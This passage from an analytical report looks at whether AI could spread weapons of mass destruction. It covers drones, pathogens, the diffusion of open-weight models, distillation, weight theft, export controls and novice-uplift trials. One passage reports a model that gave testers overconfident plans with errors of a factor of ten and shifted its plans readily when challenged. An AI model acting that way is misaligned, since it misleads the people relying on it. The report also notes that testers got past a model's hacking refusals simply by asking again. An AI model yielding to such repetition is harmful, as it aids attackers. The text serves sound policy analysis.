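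Defenders can use AI too. Allan Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel model cyberattack as a search for a limited number of software flaws. Extra effort on both sides at first helps the attacker, who may need only one flaw, but eventually helps the defender, who finds nearly all of them. The danger would be greatest at intermediate levels of effort, especially for old industrial systems whose owners rarely update them. Fearon adds that armies unsure whether an enemy has penetrated their systems may be less willing to start a complicated operation, which could make peace slightly more likely.

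### Drones

Drones have already changed how armies fight. Fearon credits them with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russian advances. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled deep into Russia by lorry. American officials estimated that the raid destroyed about ten aircraft. Ukraine said it used as many pilots as drones. AI could replace the pilots and make the drones less dependent on radio signals that defenders can jam, so a few people might control thousands of drones.

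So far, large numbers have not made drones a weapon of mass destruction. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia launched about 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine, its largest drone attack up to then. Ukraine reported stopping more than 90 per cent of them, and fewer than ten people died. But these were mostly large, slow aircraft aimed at fixed targets, not small ones that hunted for people.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a lethal drone the size of a large beetle would take up about 16 cubic centimetres, so ten billion of them, more than one for every person alive, would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. They would be easy to hide but difficult to make. The world's factories produce a little over a billion smartphones a year, so ten billion drones would take about eight years of comparable output. Engineers have built an agile flying robot the size of a bumblebee, but it drew its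 power through a wire.

Much depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. If one drone in ten killed someone, an attack would need 12 billion drones to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, but only ten million to kill a million people. Ukraine said it built more than two million drones in 2024. Those were much larger than beetles and few were autonomous, but a major power could plausibly build ten million small ones without an industrial revolution.

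MacAskill and Moorhouse think drones may favour offence, because a swarm currently costs much less than protection against it. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defence, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where drones can find them. Both could be right, since Fearon is discussing the capture of territory, and an attacker who only wants to kill people does not need to send troops across open ground.

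### Pathogens and mirror bacteria

An attacker needs at least one drone for each victim, but an infectious disease copies itself as it spreads. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an engineered disease could be worse. AI would mainly give attackers expertise, and researchers have begun running trials to measure how much it helps novices.

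Practical laboratory skill would remain scarce, and a design that looks deadly on a computer might fail in people. Fearon quotes a 2025 review that found experts "remain divided" on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. He also doubts that a disease could easily be aimed at one population, because human genes and immune systems vary so much.

Mirror bacteria are more speculative. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be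 safe. They thought creating one was at least a decade away, but AI might shorten that time.

A mirror bacterium would be useless as a weapon to almost everyone, because it could kill its maker's own people and crops. It might appeal to the few people who would destroy civilization even if they died too, or to an isolated government that wanted a doomsday threat. An accident seems at least as likely as an attack, since a researcher could create the bacterium for peaceful reasons and fail to contain it.

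### Larger arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing

Building far larger nuclear arsenals would require much more industry but no new science. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict an "industrial explosion" once robots can build the factories that make more robots. In one of their examples, an automated factory takes two years to build a copy of itself, and three-quarters of all such factories are building more. Industry then doubles about every two and a half years and grows a thousandfold in 25 years. They think it might double in months instead. If it doubled every six months, a thousandfold increase would take five years.

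Governments would still have to want more warheads. The world's economic output has more than doubled since 1986, while the number of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths, so industrial capacity has not been the limit for a long time. An effective missile defence could lead governments to want more, because building more warheads is an obvious way to overwhelm it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that arsenals many times larger than today's would make a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, much more likely.

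Atomically precise manufacturing could remove many of the material bottlenecks at once. In principle, a machine that placed individual molecules could turn cheap raw materials into almost any stable object, including drones and other weapons. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins in living cells, are evidence that limited versions of such a machine are possible, but not that anyone could build a general-purpose one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology to come late in the period of rapid progress and see limited value in preparing for it now. That timing makes it a weak reason to expect several new weapons within a few years.

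### Chemical and biological weapons in the twentieth century

The usual definition of weapons of mass destruction includes chemical and biological weapons, so the nuclear era already had more than one kind. Several states had these weapons, with or without nuclear ones, and no catastrophe followed.

Chemical weapons were not destructive enough to match nuclear weapons. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1% of military deaths. Armies soon issued masks, and a change of wind could blow the gas back at the attackers. Nerve agents, which German chemists discovered in the 1930s, are far deadlier, but they too harm only people near where they are released. An attacker would need a huge number of shells or aircraft to kill as many people with them as one nuclear bomb could.

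Fear of retaliation also seems to have held states back. Germany had thousands of tonnes of nerve agent by the end of the Second World War and did not use it, even in defeat. The Allies had no nerve agents, but German leaders suspected they did. Fearon cites research by the political scientist James Morrow that emphasises mutual deterrence in that war. States were less restrained when the victims could not retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens, killing as many as 5,000 people in the town of Halabja in 1988.

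It is harder to explain why biological weapons have been used so little, and Fearon finds no consensus. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The United States abandoned its programme in 1969, and a treaty signed in 1972 banned the weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

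One likely reason for restraint with biological weapons is that a contagious disease could infect the attacker's own population, while one that does not spread from person to person has some of the same limits as gas. A secret weapon also cannot deter an enemy that does not know it exists. Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, had even less appeal because they kill few people quickly. Iraq tested one in 1987 and dropped the project.

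Who held the weapons probably mattered as much as how they worked. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stocks of chemical weapons, could already destroy each other with nuclear ones, so another means of killing millions added little to the danger. American officials also had a reason to support a ban on germ weapons, because they saw that these cheap weapons would mainly help countries without a nuclear arsenal.

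This history is fairly reassuring about the existing nuclear powers, but not about people who have no country to lose. A government that could protect its own population from a disease would also lose one of the main reasons not to use it as a weapon.

### From an idea to a weapon

Inventing a weapon is often a small part of acquiring one. Fearon gives the example of an AGI that has brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work. Someone must still build the factories, organise production and make many small decisions about both. The armed forces then have to decide how to use the drones, who will command them and what training the crews need. People and departments want different things and conceal what they know, and a more intelligent adviser cannot simply make them agree. Fearon therefore thinks the greatest military advantage may go to whoever uses AGI to make their arms industry much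 more efficient.

The first atomic bombs show that a rich and frightened government can manufacture a new weapon within the kind of period that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and several governments soon knew that a bomb might be possible. Only the United States built one during the war, and about nine-tenths of its spending on the project went on constructing plants and producing bomb material. Even so, it tested a bomb six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

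They would answer Fearon that robots could replace much of the human labour in those factories and AI could make many of the decisions. That might eventually remove most of the delay, but people would still have to build the first generation of robots and factories. Until then, his objection applies strongly to drone fleets and nuclear arsenals, and much less to cyberattack, which needs no factory, or to a disease that spreads by itself. Fearon accepts the exception for disease. He writes that manufacturing and delivery have probably been a major obstacle for terrorists with chemical or biological weapons, and that AGI would be especially dangerous if it made self-spreading agents easy to invent.

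### Effects through information

AGI might affect security more through information than through weapons. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, calls AGI "cognitive infrastructure" that could help governments predict each other's behaviour and avoid misunderstandings. She considers the period before AGI more dangerous than its arrival, because states will not know how close their rivals are and may act on a wrong guess. In her view, a quick and open race could be safer than a slow and secretive one.

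Fearon expects more harm from what he calls mass subversion. Individuals, small groups and governments could use AGI to run better propaganda campaigns. He thinks many competing campaigns would probably leave people divided and unwilling to trust anyone, as social media has already begun to do. He considers it fanciful that an AGI's owner could make most people believe whatever the owner liked.

Distrust could make other attacks deadlier, though it would not itself kill 1.2 billion people. Vaccination and quarantine work only if enough people follow official advice, and a government that few people believe would struggle to organise either. Fearon points out that subversion also makes it harder for a society to use AGI's ideas for anything that needs large-scale cooperation, good or bad. A divided country might therefore find it harder to build a huge drone fleet. A few people working on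 a pathogen would not face this difficulty, and a divided society would be less able to respond to their attack.

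## How does the spread of AI differ from the spread of nuclear weapons?

If a weapon is hard to make without AI, the number of people who could make it depends on how many people can get a capable model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. Training one of the best models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money, but copying the file afterwards costs almost nothing. Nuclear weapons can't be copied this way, because a state's hundredth bomb needs about as much uranium or plutonium as its first.

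### How a capability leaves its first developer

A second organisation can train its own model. Training gets cheaper every year because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing, but it still takes chips, data and skilled staff.

AI spreads much faster when developers publish it. Some release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers cannot withdraw these models once they are released. Nor can they monitor private copies or ban a dangerous user, and users can remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks when AISI tested it, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

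Most of the best models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Customers can use the models, but the developer can watch for misuse and close their accounts. These customers are roughly like allies under American nuclear protection, which get some of the benefit of nuclear weapons without having any.

Customers can also copy part of a strong model's capability by asking it a huge number of questions and training a smaller model on its answers, a method loosely called distillation. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Around 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) can be enough to distil a strong reasoning model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Small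 copies lose much of the capability. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of advanced science questions, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

Someone could also steal the weights. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. The theft of weights would probably be harder to notice than the theft of a warhead, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. The thief can then pass on as many copies as they like.

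Finally, people who change jobs take ideas with them, and competitors can work out a good deal from what a company publishes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Within months of OpenAI releasing its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several other companies had their own. But Epoch AI notes that staff and ideas also move towards the richest companies, so this movement does not consistently help companies that are behind.

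### How far behind the followers are

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI compared models using an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it counted back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag was six months if the open-weight model had to score higher than the leading model.

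In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. AISI and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, cover hacking separately.

| Measurement | Ability | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
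| Epoch AI | General | January–May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | April | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | July | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Summer | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed by its tests. The gap in general ability may be wider than Epoch AI's figure. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their best models.

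A model that is only a few months behind on one measure can also be much less skilled on others. By July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish that month, could take over UK AISI's simulated company network once in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview had managed three in ten in April. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached only step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and K3 did so in none.

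Open-weight models can still be good enough to do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models have also become more useful for ordinary work. They think nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for anything of economic value in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

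Few organisations can train models at this level. By late May 2026, at least six had a model that matched or beat the score of GPT-5, released the previous August. These were the American companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. Z.ai fell short by less than a tenth of a point. Epoch AI also found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. The leading group in AI therefore includes fewer countries than the nine nuclear-armed states. However, CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier, and anyone can download the models they publish.

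The Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries warned in April that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Axios adds that some models from outside the United States may have fewer safeguards.

### The falling price of GPT-2

OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and at first withheld the full version because it feared misuse. The cost of training such a model fell roughly 600-fold in the next seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, quoted in Willison (2026). The original run used 32 processors for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy could train a model that did slightly better on a set of 22 tests for $73, using eight newer processors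 for about three hours at about $3 an hour each.

At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $1 million in five years. The cost could fall faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to train a model of fixed ability drops four- to fivefold a year, though the uncertainty range runs from no improvement to tenfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. If the computing requirement falls fourfold a year, the two trends together would cut the cost about sixfold a year, and the $100 million model would cost $1 million in just over two and a half years.

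Using a model has become cheaper as well. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The paper attributes about threefold of this to better methods, and the rest to better chips and stronger competition. An older estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. That estimate used the price per token, so it didn't account for newer models often using many more tokens for the same task.

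AI companies have since made large price cuts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80 per cent in the summer of 2026. In AISI's tests, a long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other two, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Claude Opus 4.5.

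### Why the leaders stay ahead

Cheaper computing helps the leading AI developers too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects that happen at once. The access effect lets more organisations afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets any given budget buy a better model. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone who spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better model.

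Suppose that one company spends $1 billion on a model and another spends $100 million, and that the cost of building a given model falls sixfold a year. After about fifteen months, the second company can afford the model that the first has today. But by then the first company's $1 billion also buys ten times as much, so the second is still fifteen months behind even though the older capability has spread.

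In practice the leaders also raise their budgets. The computing used to train the best language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. If the first company in the example raised its spending at that rate while the second's stayed flat, the first would outspend the second by 35 to 1 after a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

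Richer developers may also gain more from new methods. An earlier estimate held that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves more computing the larger the model is. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has favoured developers with the most computing power.

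The lag of four to eight months is shorter than a tenfold gap in computing alone would predict. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly below GPT-5, which was less than six months older. Moonshot used about one-eleventh as much computing, by Epoch AI's rough figures. If better methods reduce the computing needed four- to fivefold a year, they would account for only about a twofold saving over that time, leaving a five- or sixfold gap unexplained. Distillation could explain much of that gap. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a developer come very close to the leading models' broad abilities with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. Training aimed at the tests could also explain some of the gap, and the estimate of GPT-5's computing is speculative.

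A lead that depends on whether followers can copy the leader is less secure than one that depends on money, but the leader can protect it by keeping its best models private. It could then use those models to speed up its own research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap within a few years, even if the difference in computing power stays the same.

The size of the lead may not matter much for the danger from weapons. Pilz and colleagues point out that a better model brings little advantage once performance on a task has reached its ceiling. Waltz made a similar point about missiles, since an old one can still destroy a city. If a model is skilled enough to design a dangerous pathogen, it stays dangerous however good newer models become. A lead helps only if defenders can use the better model to protect people. Pilz and colleagues think this could work for software, where defenders could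 use a leading model to find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, which may favour the attacker too heavily.

### The argument that weapons will spread by default

Some writers argue that AI will spread the means of mass destruction without anyone deciding to spread them. They start by distinguishing weapons limited by materials from weapons limited by knowledge. Even with perfect technical advice, a nuclear programme would still have to pay to enrich uranium. Biological weapons need far less equipment, so expert advice would remove more of the difficulty of making them.

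Companies have good reasons to build AI systems that could also help people cause harm. A model that helps chemists find cheaper industrial chemicals may also be able to help someone make a poison, and one that tests a bank's security can also be used to attack it. Once such a model exists, smaller and smaller organisations can afford it as costs fall. Encryption spread this way. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996, but it relaxed most of its export controls within a few years because people everywhere could run the software on ordinary computers.

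The evidence for falling costs is strong, but it is less certain that lack of knowledge is what stops most would-be attackers. The argument also emphasizes falling costs, which spread AI more slowly than open publication does. It would take roughly two and a half to five years for the cost of a $100 million model to fall to $1 million, whereas open-weight developers have been giving away comparable models in well under a year. That makes the near-term danger greater than the argument implies, but also easier to influence, because a few companies decide whether to publish. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba and Meta have both shown signs of keeping more of their models closed.

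If every developer stopped publishing, a small group might have to wait years instead of months for a given capability, but falling costs would eventually let it afford one. Nuclear weapons also seemed likely to spread widely by default when Kennedy made his forecast in 1963, but governments prevented it. It helped that bombs stayed hard to build. A bomb still needs about as much enriched uranium as it did then, while the computing needed for a fixed AI capability may fall by three-quarters in a year.

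### The nuclear brakes applied to AI

The table takes the seven things that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and asks whether each would slow the spread of AI.

| Nuclear brake | Does it hold for AI? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Partly. Training the best models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, but running a copy takes few | Chip makers and cloud companies would have to know who uses their chips and for what |
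| Cost and organisational skill | Yes for training at the frontier, no for using a published model | Developers would have to stop publishing their most capable models |
| Treaty and inspections | No. No treaty limits AI capability, and software gives inspectors nothing to weigh | Governments would have to agree on limits and admit inspectors to large data centres |
| Export controls | Partly for chips, hardly at all for published models | The United States and China would have to restrict the same things |
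| Alliance guarantees | Weakly. Military protection does not replace the commercial value of AI | Leading states would have to give allies access they trusted enough to do without their own models |
| Sanctions, sabotage and military strikes | Yes against a large data centre, no against copies | Governments would have to act before the weights got out |
| Weak demand | No. Almost every government and large company wants better AI | Developers would have to remove dangerous skills without losing the useful ones |

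None of the seven holds fully once a model's weights are public. Several still hold at the frontier, which is consistent with how few countries have reached it.

### Chips and uranium

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. This group of suppliers is even smaller than the one that restricted nuclear exports after 1975. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI expects these controls, along with China's difficulty in producing its own chips, to keep the gap between American and Chinese AI from narrowing much for two or three years, but it is much less sure about what happens after that. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent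 computing power abroad. Renting has no nuclear parallel, because a country can't enrich uranium remotely in someone else's centrifuges.

Chips are also a weaker barrier than fissile material because a developer needs most of them only once, to train the model. Every bomb contains its own fissile material, but a model that took thousands of chips to train may run on a single server. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

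Training a strong model also takes only a small share of the world's chips. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, 2,000 of them could do the final training run in twelve weeks. At $3 an hour for each chip, this would cost about $12 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could in principle do the same run in under three hours.

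### Civilian use and inspection

Nuclear inspectors can learn a good deal about a programme's purpose from how far it enriches uranium. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 5 per cent or less, so a government that enriches to 60 per cent invites suspicion. AI has no comparable measure, because the same model may help one user develop a vaccine and another alter a virus, and it would look identical in both places. Civil nuclear programmes made proliferation easier to notice, but civilian AI is so common that a dangerous project could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary ones.

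Inspectors would have the best chance of detecting powerful AI before and during training, because the finished product is a file. Today's largest data centres use almost a gigawatt of electricity, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build, so one would be very hard to hide. But a cluster of 2,000 chips needs only a few megawatts and could sit in an ordinary commercial building.

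Some proposed rules for AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such a threshold covers the first model with a new capability but misses the smaller ones that acquire it later. *Small models, big threats* (2026) makes this objection about models with under 30 billion parameters. It argues that several kinds of harmful campaign need only modest computing power, which is a problem for any controls aimed at the largest models. A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but would soon have to supervise many harmless projects.

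### China's draft export controls

Because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, China's government could do more than any other to slow this kind of spread. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or vital information systems. It would also prohibit exporting some methods for designing advanced AI chips.

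China's draft AI export controls treat handing over a technology differently from selling the use of it. They cover Chinese companies that install restricted models abroad, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exclude access through a programming interface, the usual way for businesses to buy AI over the internet. This distinction is sensible for non-proliferation because a seller can end a customer's access but cannot recall a model it has handed over. Some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft appeared, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains.

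However, the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and would give open-source exports a simplified licence. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. If the final rules keep these terms, a Chinese company might need permission to install a restricted model for one foreign customer, while anyone could still download the models it had already published. The licence would still let Beijing block a future release that it considered too dangerous.

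The Nuclear Suppliers Group worked because rival exporters agreed to withhold the same equipment from the same buyers. China's draft and the American chip controls are instead meant mainly to keep an advantage over the other country. Each government restricts what its rival most wants, so neither has much reason to restrict a model that is a few months out of date, although such a model may be all a small group needs.

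## Can a small group turn AI help into a mass-casualty weapon?

An AI model that anyone can download is dangerous in a small group's hands only if the group's main obstacle is a lack of expertise. Pessimists think this is true of biological weapons. They argue that expertise has been the main barrier because companies already sell the laboratory equipment to ordinary researchers. AI can now supply that expertise, and a model without safeguards will answer questions that a human expert might report to the police. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using AI instead of other available tools.

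Even modest help from AI could greatly raise a small group's chance of success, because an attack takes many steps and failure at any one can stop it. If a project has ten independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole project succeeds about once in a thousand tries. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70 per cent, the project succeeds about once in 35 tries.

Sceptics can use the same arithmetic. If one of the ten steps has a 1 per cent chance of success and AI does nothing to improve it, the whole project's chance of success cannot exceed 1 per cent, even if the other nine steps become certain. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled such chains in a 2020 paper on biological risk. They found that the hardest step largely decides who can succeed, so a successful attacker would probably have a lot of resources, even though attackers with few resources are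 far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, attackers with few resources soon become the more likely source of an attack.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that had almost everything it needed to make a biological weapon except competence in biology. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and assets that some estimates put at a billion dollars. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology, ran its biological programme.

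Between 1990 and 1995, members of the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. In the summer of 1993, people living near one of the cult's buildings complained about a foul smell. Members had been releasing anthrax there, but it was a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. The authorities took years to work out what had happened.

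The cult's chemists were more successful. They made the nerve agent sarin, which Aum used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks injured thousands more. The two programmes shared a leader, funding and a need for secrecy, but a more capable specialist ran the chemical one. Pessimists can fairly argue that expertise made the difference, although growing a microbe may simply have been harder for Aum than making a chemical.

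Better advice might not have changed the result. A good AI model could probably have helped Endo learn that his anthrax was harmless, but he would have had to ask, and then pass on the bad news. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security, concluded that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes but distorted how members developed and judged them. Aum had murdered members who tried to leave. Like the Iraqi centrifuge team, its scientists had good reason to report progress they had not made.

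An AI adviser might even have encouraged them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model tended to give expert testers optimistic plans, with assurances that practical obstacles would not be a problem. The model readily revised the plans when testers objected. Some of its calculations were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures were guesses. Testers who knew enough to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while less knowledgeable testers carried them forward.

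The sarin programme also shows how much can go wrong even with expertise. Aum built a plant to make the agent by the tonne but never got it working properly. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's headquarters, so members destroyed their stock. When they expected a police raid that March, they rushed to make a new batch. It was of poor quality, and advice from an AI could not have given them more time to make it.

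Aum's secrecy held up surprisingly well, though. The police did not stop the cult for years, despite the smell in Tokyo, the deaths in Matsumoto and repeated complaints from neighbours and members' families. With a competent AI adviser, Aum would probably have killed some people with germs, because it would have avoided its most basic mistake. To kill a million people, it would also have had to master production and delivery, which its chemists had failed to do.

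A smaller group could avoid some of these problems. One person working with AI has no frightened subordinates and fewer accomplices who might talk, but would have to do all the laboratory work alone.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The strongest evidence on whether AI can replace laboratory training comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks with a harmless virus on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous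 biology turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Its designers had assumed beforehand that AI would roughly double that number. A panel of biology experts and skilled forecasters, who had not seen the results, predicted about the same increase.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
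| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks, as did four of the 77 with it. These numbers are too small to tell whether AI helped or hindered. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

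Other measures suggest AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

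The participants' behaviour helps explain why the effect was so small. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it than by reading about it. The models often made mistakes about genetic sequences and materials, and novices could not recognise these mistakes. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

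In some ways the trial's participants had an easier job than an attacker would. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose their materials from a stocked inventory. They did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, test a weapon, produce it in quantity or hide their work. Testing is especially hard for a group developing a new disease, because it cannot find out how well the disease spreads among people without infecting some.

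In other ways the trial may understate the danger. Participants had four hours of training in using AI and could work only in the daily sessions, whereas a real attacker could spend a year learning. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, but stresses that it covers only novices doing laboratory work. A trial with teams of experts would be much harder to run, and the author wants researchers to start piloting one now.

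### Results on paper

AI has helped novices much more when the whole task can be done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The novices did not get the most out of the models, which often did better on their own.

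The experts in that comparison had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, so the scores do not show what an expert could achieve in a normal working week. In a separate test of practical virology problems, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions chosen to match their specialities. But the test measured whether the model gave the right advice, which someone would still have to carry out.

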